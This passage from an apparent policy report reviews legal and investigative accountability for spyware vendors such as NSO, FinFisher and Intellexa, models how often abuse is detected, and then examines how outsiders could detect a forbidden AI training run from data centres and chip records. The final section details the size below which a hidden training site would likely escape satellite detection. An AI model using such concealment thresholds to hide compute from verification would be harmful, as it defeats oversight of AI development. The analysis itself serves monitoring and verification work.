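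After prosecutors seized its accounts, FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* reports that prosecutors charged four former executives in May 2023. No FinFisher executive had a criminal conviction when the digital rights network EDRi reviewed such cases in its 2026 *Predatorgate*.

This is the clearest example of outside evidence leading to the enforcement of an export rule, but it depended on the unusual fact that Germany had licensed no exports of similar software. If it had licensed even a few, the campaigners would have needed to know whether one of the licences covered Turkey.

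### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

WhatsApp had its own evidence and could sue NSO without waiting for a prosecutor. It did so in California in October 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to send malicious code to about 1,400 devices. NSO replied that foreign governments had carried out the attacks and that it shared their immunity from lawsuits. A federal appeals court rejected the immunity claim in November 2021 because NSO was a private company, not a foreign state. This distinction helps explain why vendors face lawsuits in American courts more often than the governments that buy from them.

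The lawsuit also let WhatsApp demand NSO's internal evidence. NSO argued that much of it, including the code for Pegasus, consisted of state secrets that it could not legally produce in the United States. Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, says that winning this dispute opened up discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence.

The court ruled for WhatsApp against NSO Group in late 2024, and in 2025 a jury awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that in October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton reduced that to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The final judgment was $4,447,190, under 3 per cent of the jury's figure, according to *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). In December 2025 Hamilton refused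 to suspend the injunction while NSO appealed.

The result is not final, because NSO is contesting its liability, the injunction and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*). It was still filing arguments in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

The injunction probably worries NSO more than the money. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp* quotes NSO's warning to the judge that such an order could "force NSO out of business". NSO had reason to exaggerate because it was trying to avoid the injunction, and it was still defending itself in court a year later.

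In June 2026 Meta said it had disrupted new phishing attempts linked to NSO and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta's evidence came from Andrew Blaich, one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts whose registration patterns, device information and connections to known servers resembled those of earlier NSO tests. WhatsApp didn't explain in detail how he had found them because it feared spyware companies would use the information to avoid detection.

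On 16 October Hamilton refused the request. She said WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, objected that requiring companies to reveal their detection methods would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had dropped its lawsuit against NSO in September 2024, also to avoid exposing security information.

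Hamilton found only that WhatsApp had failed to prove NSO violated the injunction, not that NSO had obeyed it. But WhatsApp faces the same conflict between proving its claims and keeping the details secret as Citizen Lab did over the Catalan cases. Even if WhatsApp gave the court the details confidentially, NSO's lawyers would normally be entitled to see them.

People whose phones are attacked have had more trouble getting courts to hear their cases. An American court dismissed a Salvadoran journalist's lawsuit against NSO, and the dismissal went to appeal. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* argues that the WhatsApp trial undermines NSO's complaint that the United States is an inconvenient place to defend such cases, because NSO's witnesses came to California and testified.

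### The convictions in Greece

The first criminal convictions of spyware executives in the EU began with phone examinations. According to Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026), the lab's researchers published evidence of Predator in Greece in late 2021 and later confirmed infections on the phones of Thanasis Koukakis, an investigative journalist, and Artemis Seaford, a former manager at Meta. Reporters United and Inside Story, two Greek investigative outlets, uncovered much of the network behind the attacks.

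The first consequences were political. In August 2022, the head of Greece's intelligence service, EYP, resigned. So did Grigoris Demetriades, the prime minister's nephew and the official who oversaw the agency.

A criminal case against the state depended on the Supreme Court's prosecutors, who cleared the state in 2024. OCCRP's *Greek Supreme Court Chief Prosecutor Exonerates Intel Service of Spyware Attack* quotes the chief prosecutor, Georgia Adeilini, as saying that no government agency or official was involved with Predator. Arab News' *Greek court to deliver verdict on 2022 spyware scandal* reports that the inquiry questioned only two proven victims and never requested access to the bank accounts of the company that marketed the spyware. The inquiry also did not question the employees who had hurriedly moved the company's servers out of their office in December 2021.

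So only private individuals stood trial. On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with Sara Hamou, the former executive Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company had procured Predator. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) lists the offences as illegally accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems. The court found that there were 87 victims.

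The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, but Maltezou and Souliotis of Reuters report that each can serve at most eight years. All four deny the charges, and their sentences are suspended until the appeal. To Vima's *Greece Wiretapping Case Appeal Set for December 2026* gives the hearing date as 11 December 2026.

The trial judge also asked prosecutors to consider whether others, including Merom Harpaz, had taken part, and whether the evidence supported espionage charges. Konstantinos Tzavellas, by then the Supreme Court's prosecutor, refused on 27 April. The Greek newspaper To Vima explains that a prosecutor can reopen an archived case only on new evidence, and Tzavellas held that the original investigators had already known about the material from the trial. He rejected espionage charges because nobody had proved that the victims' phones contained classified documents.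 Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for several victims, argued that Tzavellas should have withdrawn because he had previously overseen EYP as a prosecutor.

Dilian's defamation suit against Koukakis in Israel produced evidence that did look new. Politis' *New Filing in Israel Reignites Greek Wiretapping Case* (2026) reports that in the suit, which became public in July, Dilian wrote that Intellexa's founder had sold Predator to Greek state authorities and that the sale was "entirely legal". He denied helping EYP carry out illegal surveillance. The government's spokesman dismissed the statement as a lawyer's assertions. To Vima reported that in August Tzavellas's successor, Evangelos Bakelas, citing legal grounds, rejected four requests to reopen the case.

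Dilian has a strong motive to blame the state, and a sale alone wouldn't prove which agency attacked whom. But the official account is hard to believe because it requires four private individuals to have spied on a serving foreign minister and the head of the armed forces with no state involvement. The European Parliament's PEGA committee had already called this kind of explanation "highly implausible" because a private operator would not explain the choice of targets. Eight victims are now seeking more than €7 million in the civil courts, which they can do without a prosecutor reopening the case.

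### The European Parliament and governments that did not act

The PEGA committee could question witnesses and publish conclusions, but it couldn't prosecute anyone or change the law. It held hearings for more than a year, and its members visited countries including Cyprus, Greece, Hungary and Spain. It adopted its report in May 2023 and its recommendations in June. Acting on the recommendations was up to the European Commission and national governments, and TNW's *Pegasus hack of the EU’s own spyware investigator sparks calls* describes them as still largely unanswered in July 2026.

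The committee also had the usual trouble identifying customers. Spain's government announced in 2022 that somebody had used Pegasus on the phones of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and two other ministers. It blamed an "external attack", and the press suspected Morocco. But the committee's chair, Jeroen Lenaers, acknowledged that the committee had no proof, according to Digital Journal.

Paz Esteban, Spain's intelligence chief, lost her job after testifying about the Catalan cases. EDRi reports that complaints from Catalan victims have led to indictments of three NSO executives and, separately, of founders and directors of NSO and Candiru. Former intelligence chiefs in Spain and Poland also face charges. By the spring of 2026, none of the European cases had produced a final conviction of a state official. EDRi blames secrecy laws, disputes over jurisdiction, judges' lack of technical knowledge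 and, in some cases, opposition from prosecutors.

A study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament found little evidence that any signatory of the Pall Mall code had changed how it handled intrusion tools, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026). Seven signatories, including France, Germany, Greece and Italy, still hosted spyware companies or infrastructure for deploying such tools.

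The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the code was only about a year old and doesn't ban spyware companies, so their presence is not a violation. Signatories also have no reporting system, so a government could have tightened its procedures without outsiders noticing. But Greece has moved towards wider legal use. A 2022 law allows state authorities to use spyware, with safeguards that EDRi describes as still undefined.

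### Whether the penalties have reduced the trade

Candiru's spyware was still in use two and a half years after the United States added the company to its Entity List. In May 2024 Daniel Freund, a German member of the European Parliament, said that someone had targeted him with it, and the attacks on Al Jazeera through Discover-Tech's advertisements took place in 2024 and 2025. These attacks don't show that anyone violated the Entity List, which restricts what American exporters can send to Candiru, not what its customers do.

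Vendors can also continue under another name or owner, as Candiru and Paragon have. A penalty on one company does little if its staff and software can move to another. EDRi counts the "effective shutdown" of Hacking Team among civil society's successes, but the business was sold in 2019 and became Memento Labs, which still sells spyware.

Bromley and Maletta are more favourable, concluding that export controls and sanctions "have yielded significant results". Besides the records and conditions that come with licensing, they point out that sanctions let governments respond quickly to misuse, and that both measures allow governments to prosecute a company that trades without permission. They acknowledge that coverage is still incomplete.

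FinFisher is a strong example in favour of export controls. Before 2015 the same sale to Turkey might have been legal, and prosecutors would have had no licensing offence to investigate. Italy's brief freeze on Hacking Team's exports also put the company under severe financial pressure. The controls can hurt a vendor when a government is willing to use them. It is harder to say whether they have reduced abuse overall, because nobody knows how many people governments target with spyware, and some customers of a bankrupt vendor will have bought from its competitors.

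### Pressure on the investigators

Investigators have also faced retaliation. In January 2019 the Associated Press reported that men using false identities had approached two Citizen Lab researchers, including John Scott-Railton, and asked about their work on NSO. NSO denied involvement. In Greece, Reporters United and Inside Story faced many lawsuits that EDRi describes as SLAPPs, which are suits meant to silence critics by burdening them with legal costs. Dilian's suit against Koukakis may have backfired, because it gave the victims' lawyers his written statement about selling Predator to the state.

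Another weakness of outside research is that much of it depends on grants, and donors can change their priorities even when the research is still needed. For example, the Open Society Foundations, a private donor, funded the SIPRI project behind Bromley and Maletta's study. An international inspectorate can usually count on contributions from its member states.

Serving on an official inquiry doesn't protect investigators either. Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and then a member of the European Parliament, was a substitute member of the PEGA committee from March 2022 to July 2023. In May 2026 he asked Citizen Lab to examine his iPhone. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* reports with high confidence that somebody infected the phone with Pegasus on or around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023.

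The first infection came while members were exchanging drafts of the committee's report and planning a visit to Greece and Cyprus. Kouloglou was in hospital for surgery that day, and Koukakis, who had testified to the committee the month before, visited him. The second came during discussions about the final text. An attacker could have read confidential messages between members and learned whom they intended to question.

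The timing suggests that the inquiry was the target but doesn't prove it, because Kouloglou was also writing about spyware as a journalist. Citizen Lab names no government. It found no sign that Greece was responsible and knows of no evidence that Greece ever used Pegasus. The first attack involved an email address that had also appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe, so the same customer was probably behind those attacks too. The infections appear to have been present in Greece and Belgium, which suggests that the customer's licence allowed it to spy in several EU countries.

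Apple had sent Kouloglou three warnings, the first four days before the second infection, but he didn't remember receiving any. The European Parliament's technical staff offer members a spyware check, but it is optional. Three years after the committee finished its work, nobody knows whether other members' phones were infected too.

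## What these methods miss in the spyware market

Laboratories can count the spyware infections they confirm, but only vendors and their customers have records of the rest. Outsiders can get some idea of the gap by comparing confirmed cases with larger counts from technology companies, courts and intelligence agencies.

### Confirmed cases and larger counts

WhatsApp's figures from 2019 are the most useful because the company could see attacks on its own service even if the target noticed nothing. It counted about 1,400 targeted accounts. Citizen Lab volunteered to look for members of civil society among them and, according to its *NSO Group / Q Cyber Technologies* (2019), found more than 100 cases involving human rights defenders and journalists, in at least 20 countries. One company's discovery of one method of attack therefore revealed more of these victims than the dozens the lab had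 found in its previous years of examining phones and suspicious messages for Pegasus.

Those cases make up about 7 per cent of the accounts, but the other 93 per cent were not necessarily legitimate targets. Some reportedly belonged to officials and soldiers, and Citizen Lab may not have recognised every activist.

A court exhibit later gave the locations of 1,223 people whom NSO's customers had attacked through WhatsApp in April and May 2019. According to heise online's *Court names details of 1223 attacks on WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware*, 456 were in Mexico, 100 in India, 82 in Bahrain, 21 in Spain and two each in Germany and the UK. NSO correctly objected that a phone's location doesn't identify the customer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that NSO's lawyer told the judge at least eight customers were named in the evidence. Even if there were 24, each would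 have attacked about 50 people on average in those two months.

The exhibit also covers only the end of a longer campaign. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), which draws on NSO documents from the lawsuit, dates the first customer use of the WhatsApp attack to about January 2018, about 16 months before WhatsApp blocked it. If every month had been as busy as the last two, the total would be close to 10,000 targets. The real figure is probably lower, since operators often target the same people again and customers may have taken time to adopt the new method.

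The Pegasus Project's list of more than 50,000 phone numbers is larger still, and the lawsuit has made it harder to dismiss. On 9 May 2019 an NSO sales representative reported a failed test attack on an American number. The list shows that somebody selected that number the same day. Amnesty International found several such matches, which are hard to reconcile with NSO's denials. The matches also show that some entries are test phones, so the list isn't an exact count of victims.

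Apple publishes the number of countries where it has warned people, but not the number of people. It warned people in 92 countries in the April 2024 round, according to Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024). The number was 100 in a 2025 round and 110 in August 2026. Apple says it has warned people in more than 150 countries since 2021. The rise between rounds could mean that governments are using more spyware or that Apple is getting better at detecting it.

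In Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), John Scott-Railton called the scale of public posts about the August warnings "pretty unprecedented" and inferred that a much larger number of warnings had gone unpublicised. He may well be right, but TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (2026) notes that the alerts now appear on the iPhone's lock screen, so some of the extra posts may have come from people who would have missed an email.

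For governments, the gap between the public record and the intelligence estimates looks much smaller. In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that 80 countries had bought intrusion software over ten years and that hackers were using surveillance software against thousands of people a year, according to the British engineering institution IET. By April 2026 its estimate was about 100 countries, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) uses public evidence alone and counts 74 governments that bought such tools between 2011 and 2023.

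The two counts differ slightly in what they cover. The British figure includes hackers for hire, while Feldstein and Kot include tools that extract data from a phone the police have already seized. Without a British list of countries, outsiders can't check how much the counts overlap. Still, outsiders seem to know about a large share of the buyers but only a very small share of the targets.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from two incomplete lists. If Apple had warned 100 people in a country and a laboratory had separately found 50 victims, 10 of whom were also on Apple's list, the laboratory would have found a tenth of Apple's cases. If it had found the same share of all victims, the total would be about 500. But Apple doesn't publish the names of the people it warns. Laboratories also find many victims because Apple warned those people, which makes the overlap too large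 and the estimate too low.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose each target has a chance *q* that a laboratory examines their phone, and each examination has a chance *d* of finding the spyware. Investigators then find any one target with chance *qd* and miss that target with chance 1 − *qd*. If the targets' chances are independent, investigators miss all *n* of a customer's targets with chance (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. The chance that they find at least one is therefore:

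1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ

With *q* at 2 per cent and *d* at 50 per cent, a customer with 5 targets has about a 5 per cent chance of exposure, and a customer with 50 has about a 39 per cent chance. The odds pass one in two at 69 targets. The table keeps *d* at 50 per cent and varies the other two numbers:

| Chance that a laboratory examines a target's phone | 5 targets | 50 targets | 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
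| 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 20% | 41% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Governments that use spyware heavily are therefore likely to be caught, while those that use it sparingly usually are not. The model also explains why the public can know of so many governments and so few victims. If laboratories examine the phones of 2 per cent of a government's 500 targets, at least one laboratory will almost certainly detect that government, but on average they will find only five of the targets.

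The Pegasus Project gives a rough idea of realistic values. Amnesty examined 67 phones, equivalent to about 0.13 per cent of the numbers on the list, and found traces on 55 per cent of those phones. So 50 per cent is a reasonable guess for *d*, but 2 per cent may be too high for *q*. Both of the project's percentages are imprecise measures of these values, because operators didn't attack every number on the list and other laboratories examined some of the phones separately.

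Many customers may also have few targets. Pegasus licences limit how many people a customer can target and how many phones it can infect at once. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group covering West Asia and North Africa, describes a leaked 2022 offer from Intellexa of 10 simultaneous infections for €8 million. An agency that watched the same ten people all year would have about a 10 per cent chance of exposure at the middle values, and one that kept changing targets would have a higher chance.

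The most doubtful assumption is that each target's chance of being examined is independent of the others'. Targets of the same government often know each other, speak the same language and have the same access to help. The 2 per cent average could, for example, arise because a tenth of customers have targets with a 20 per cent chance of being examined, while the other customers' targets are never examined. The average customer with 50 targets would then have about a 10 per cent chance of exposure, not 39 per cent.

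Once investigators find one victim, they are more likely to find others. In hundreds of cases, Amnesty International has never seen two Pegasus customers share an attack account or domain, so an analyst who finds an account on one phone can look for it on the phones of the victim's colleagues. This helps explain why confirmed cases often come in groups, such as the 30 or more Thai activists whose infections Citizen Lab found (The Record, *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*). Searching this way helps investigators find more of an exposed customer's victims, but it doesn't help them find the first victim.

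The formula can also underestimate a careful government's risk of being detected. Customers of the same vendor often use the same exploit, so a government with only five targets can be detected even if it makes no mistakes. When WhatsApp discovered NSO's attack in 2019, it could see the targets of customers who used the exploit sparingly as well as those who used it heavily.

The model also assumes that laboratories never mistake a clean phone for an infected one, and that finding a victim identifies the customer, though it often does not.

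### Whose phones laboratories examine

The chance of an examination varies greatly between targets. Apple directs people it warns to Access Now's helpline, which serves civil society. By 2021 the helpline had handled 10,000 requests about problems from harassment and censorship to malware, according to Access Now (2021). A suspected drug trafficker who gets the same warning may not tell anyone, and a government minister or company director can go to their own security staff, who have little reason to publish what they find.

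The Pegasus Project's list suggests that published forensic cases underrepresent politicians and officials. Feldstein and Kot report that reporters identified just over 1,000 people on the list, including more than 600 politicians and officials, 189 journalists and 85 human rights activists. Journalists and activists made up only about a quarter of the people identified, but most published forensic cases are about them. The comparison is imperfect because reporters can match a phone number to a minister more easily than to a private citizen.

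Infected relatives are also easy to miss. In its training material, NSO suggests infecting people close to a target who is too cautious to be attacked directly. A politician may know to worry about spyware, but a cousin with no public role has much less reason to ask for an examination.

The type of phone also biases what investigators find. Android accounts for about 72 per cent of smartphones worldwide, according to figures cited by SMEX, but laboratories can confirm infections more easily on iPhones, and Apple warns only its own customers. NSO's WhatsApp attacks targeted Android phones, so the best count of victims from any single campaign covers the phones that laboratories are worst at checking. Politicians and journalists may own iPhones more often than other people do, so Android's share of victims could be smaller than its share of the market.

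Victims also need to find investigators they trust who speak their language. WhatsApp's list had 58 people in Pakistan and 54 in Indonesia, compared with 21 in Spain. Yet Spain has one of the most detailed victim studies, because Citizen Lab had contacts in the Catalan independence movement. The list and the study cover different periods and methods of attack, but where published cases appear probably depends as much on where investigators have local contacts as on where governments use spyware.

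War makes phones even harder to examine. *Hidden Spyware Use in War May Be More Widespread Than We Realize* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes how phones may be lost or destroyed before investigators can reach them. In Syria, a malicious app reportedly put Android spyware on the phones of officers in the Assad government's army, probably thousands of them. Few of those officers would have let a foreign NGO examine a phone that held military secrets.

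### Which spyware investigators recognise

NSO Group, FinFisher and Hacking Team appear most often in Feldstein and Kot's data. All three were market leaders, but the researchers think journalists may have concentrated on them and overlooked other vendors, especially after the Hacking Team leak supplied so much material. Each confirmed infection also gives analysts new indicators for the same product, which help them find more infections.

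Ranking spyware vendors by exposed cases partly measures how often they make mistakes. SMEX ran into this problem when it tried to rank the vendors most active in its region. It couldn't tell whether the top companies had the most customers or were just careless enough to get caught. It left out Paragon for lack of public information, even though it believed the company might be a large supplier there.

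A case in November 2026 suggests that unfamiliar products are still in use. Analysts found advanced spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, a spokesperson for the sea rescue group Sea-Watch. According to Biselli (2026), in *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie*, it was apparently not the software that investigators had found on other rescue activists' phones. Investigators already had good reason to watch this small community closely. The same software could have gone undetected for much longer in a group that had never come to their attention.

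Chinese and Russian tools are harder to study. Of the 188 surveillance companies that Bromley and Maletta identified, 51 per cent were in Europe and only 13 per cent in Asia and Oceania. Those figures may reflect the industry accurately, or European companies may leave more records that European researchers can read. Feldstein and Kot exclude governments' in-house operations, including those of the United States, Israel, China and Russia, because these are difficult to scrutinise.

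Investigators do occasionally detect a state's own spyware. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group with probable links to Russian military intelligence had used phone spyware against Ukrainian artillery units. But Panagiotopoulos points out that the Pall Mall Process doesn't cover tools governments develop themselves. A government that stopped buying spyware and built its own would disappear from the counts of customers without giving up surveillance.

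Cheaper software poses a different problem for investigators. Feldstein and Kot describe a Pakistan-based group that took free spyware from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and modified it slightly. Many unrelated attackers can use the same code, so finding it on a phone reveals little about who put it there.

Traces of infection fade with time, and operators can also delete Pegasus remotely. Surveillance can continue even after the spyware is gone, because an operator who copied the victim's passwords may still be able to read their online accounts. Investigators who examine the phone at that point could find nothing while someone is still reading the owner's email.

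### How long exposure takes

Even the cases that investigators do find usually become public long after the event:

| Case | First known use or sale | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's sale to Sudan | June 2012 | Suspected in February 2014, proved by the leak in July 2015 | 20 months, then 3 years |
| NSO's attacks through WhatsApp | About January 2018 | WhatsApp named NSO in October 2019 | About 21 months |
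| Pegasus attacks on Armenian public figures | 2020 | 2023 | At least 2 years |
| Pegasus on the Serbian student's phone | December 2025 | September 2026 | About 9 months |

Most of the delay in the Serbian case came before anyone had a reason to check for spyware. Apple sent its warnings in August 2026, and Citizen Lab published within weeks. Earlier warnings would therefore probably save more time than faster laboratories, if people act on them. Apple also sent warnings to Stelios Kouloglou, but no laboratory examined his phone until more than three years after its first known infection.

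These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because the table can include only cases that have been discovered. If investigators find in 2029 that a government hacked somebody in 2025, that four-year delay won't be in today's table. For the same reason, the most recent years will always appear to have fewer infections than they had. A fall in published infections between 2024 and 2026 could mean that governments used less spyware or that investigators hadn't yet found the later victims.

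### Why silence proves little

An absence of reported cases should make an observer less suspicious of a government, by an amount that depends on how many people the government is suspected of targeting. Suppose the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a government has abused spyware against 50 people or against nobody. At the middle values in the model, investigators would miss all 50 victims about 61 per cent of the time, so hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate of the chance of abuse from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent. With five suspected victims, the estimate would fall only to 49 per cent, and with 500 it would fall below 1 per cent.

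So a lack of reported cases is decent evidence against very heavy abuse in a country where laboratories examine plenty of phones, but it is no evidence where they examine none. A lack of cases is even weaker evidence that a government owns no spyware than that it isn't abusing it, because a customer that targets only genuine criminals is unlikely to produce a victim who asks Citizen Lab for help. Even the lab's accurate map of Hacking Team's customers missed 14 of 35 countries.

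A vendor's disappearance from the news is similarly hard to interpret. In SMEX's data for West Asia and North Africa, the last reported incident involving Hacking Team or its successor, Memento Labs, dates from 2015. The company still sells spyware. It may have lost its customers in the region or become better at hiding its work, and outside investigators would see the same thing in either case. Feldstein and Kot also found that governments moved from FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO Group, Cytrox (the original developer of Predator) and Candiru, so a government could stop appearing in one vendor's cases and keep spying with another's product.

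### What a random sample would show

Volunteers' phones can show that spyware exists in a country but not how common it is, because people usually ask for an examination when they already suspect something. A random sample would avoid this problem, but sampling the general public would be hopeless. If spyware had infected 10,000 of a country's 50 million phones, a sample of 1,000 would contain an infected phone only about one time in five.

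Sampling makes more sense for a group at high risk. Suppose a laboratory drew 400 names at random from a national register of journalists and examined all their phones. If 2 per cent had spyware and the laboratory could detect half of the infections, it would expect to find four, and the chance of finding none would be under 2 per cent. If it found none, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1.5 per cent of journalists had spyware on their phones. That would be evidence of restraint, which clean phones from volunteers can't provide, however many are examined.

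A laboratory could also draw separate samples of pro-government and opposition journalists to test whether a government was singling out its critics. Repeating this every year would show whether abuse was rising or falling, as long as the laboratory's ability to detect infections stayed about the same.

This would be hard to do in practice. Journalists have to protect their sources, and many would refuse to hand over their phones' records. If those who refused were the most likely targets, the sample would again be misleading. The tests would also miss spyware that nobody yet knows how to recognise, so the laboratory would need a realistic estimate of how often it misses spyware. A parliament could probably do this more easily, because it has a complete list of members and its own technical staff. But the European Parliament's spyware check is optional, so the members it covers are volunteers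 too.

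## What outsiders could see of a forbidden AI training run

Unlike a spyware attack, an AI training run leaves no infected phone to examine. It takes place on the developer's own chips, in a building the developer owns or rents, and may not affect anyone outside. If a company or government broke a training halt, it would hold the records proving the violation.

Outsiders would have to infer a large training run from what it requires and produces. It requires a building with a lot of electricity and cooling, and usually thousands of specialised chips that somebody had to make, sell and ship. It produces a model, which the developer may release or keep private. How much outsiders could learn from these traces depends mostly on how big a run has to be to break the rules.

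### Finding data centres from public evidence

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another database. For example, the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and compared those with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

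A data centre can look much like a warehouse from above, so researchers check for three features together. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites have rows of cooling units with large fans, on the roof or beside the building. Sites usually also have a line of backup diesel generators along one side and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the cooling equipment as the main reason large sites are hard to hide.

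Permit applications can provide details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments put the applications online. An application may give the number and power of the generators, the address and the owner, and sometimes blueprints. Company reports and statements by executives occasionally reveal how many chips a site holds.

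The researchers can also estimate a site's size from its fans. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched the capacity stated in a permit document. They work out how much power the computers use from the cooling capacity, then estimate the number of chips from that power and the owner's known chip purchases.

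Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The error can be larger if its researchers misidentify equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The method also works in countries where permits are scarce. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China, has 170 MW of computing equipment and as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

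It is harder to say how many sites they have missed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of whether governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, reported in July that the sites Epoch AI had located held 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has since expanded its search. It put its coverage at 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity in September 2026, across 86 sites, and at 46 per cent on 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The July figure is a share of chips and the later ones are shares of capacity, so they are not strictly comparable, but coverage has clearly grown a lot.

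Even so, the best public search has probably found only about half of the world's AI computing, though most operators now have little reason to hide. Many announce their projects, apply for permits and boast about the results. An operator planning to break a halt would do as little of this as possible.

### The smallest site that satellites can reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents by their estimate. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers beside such a small building stand out, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have them, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

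A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses about 1 MW, and ordinary air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets can cool it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with the kind of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Sharper images would not help much, because neither site looks unusual from outside.

The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it comes from one small test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it, whose capacities ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A program that finds half of all such small sites would still miss all four about one time in 16. The test is reasonable evidence that small sites are harder to find, but it can't locate the boundary precisely.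 Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A classifier can also recognise data centres very accurately and still be of limited use for finding them. If a country had a million large buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have 1,000 false leads to check by other means. Epoch AI warns that its database may omit many sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the supposed detection floor. Most of those sites would be visible in a satellite image to someone who knew where to look.

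Some large data centres have no obvious cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no fans visible from outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. But a government could use a similar design to hide a training run, since Amazon already builds such sites for ordinary commercial reasons.

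Investigators could also look for data centres in electricity records. Most buildings use less power at night, whereas a data centre's demand hardly changes. But demand is also steady at smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Utilities would also have to share the records, which they seldom do with journalists and NGOs, and an operator that generated its own power would not appear in them.

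Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator deliberately conceals the site, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They also use chip sales to estimate an upper limit. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

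A million chips would draw something like a gigawatt, so nobody is likely to have them all in one secret place. The estimate is more worrying for smaller clusters, because a violator would need only 1% of the missing chips to equip a site at the detection floor. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't reveal which building it is in.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

A rough calculation shows which training limits outsiders could hope to monitor. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 8-bit numbers. Real runs achieve much less, because the chips wait for data and for one another, and some of the work needs more precise numbers. A cautious estimate is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second per chip, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day.

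At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand H100s could finish it in a month while drawing about 1 MW, about a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 1,000 times as much computing, so even 100,000 chips would need about 290 days.

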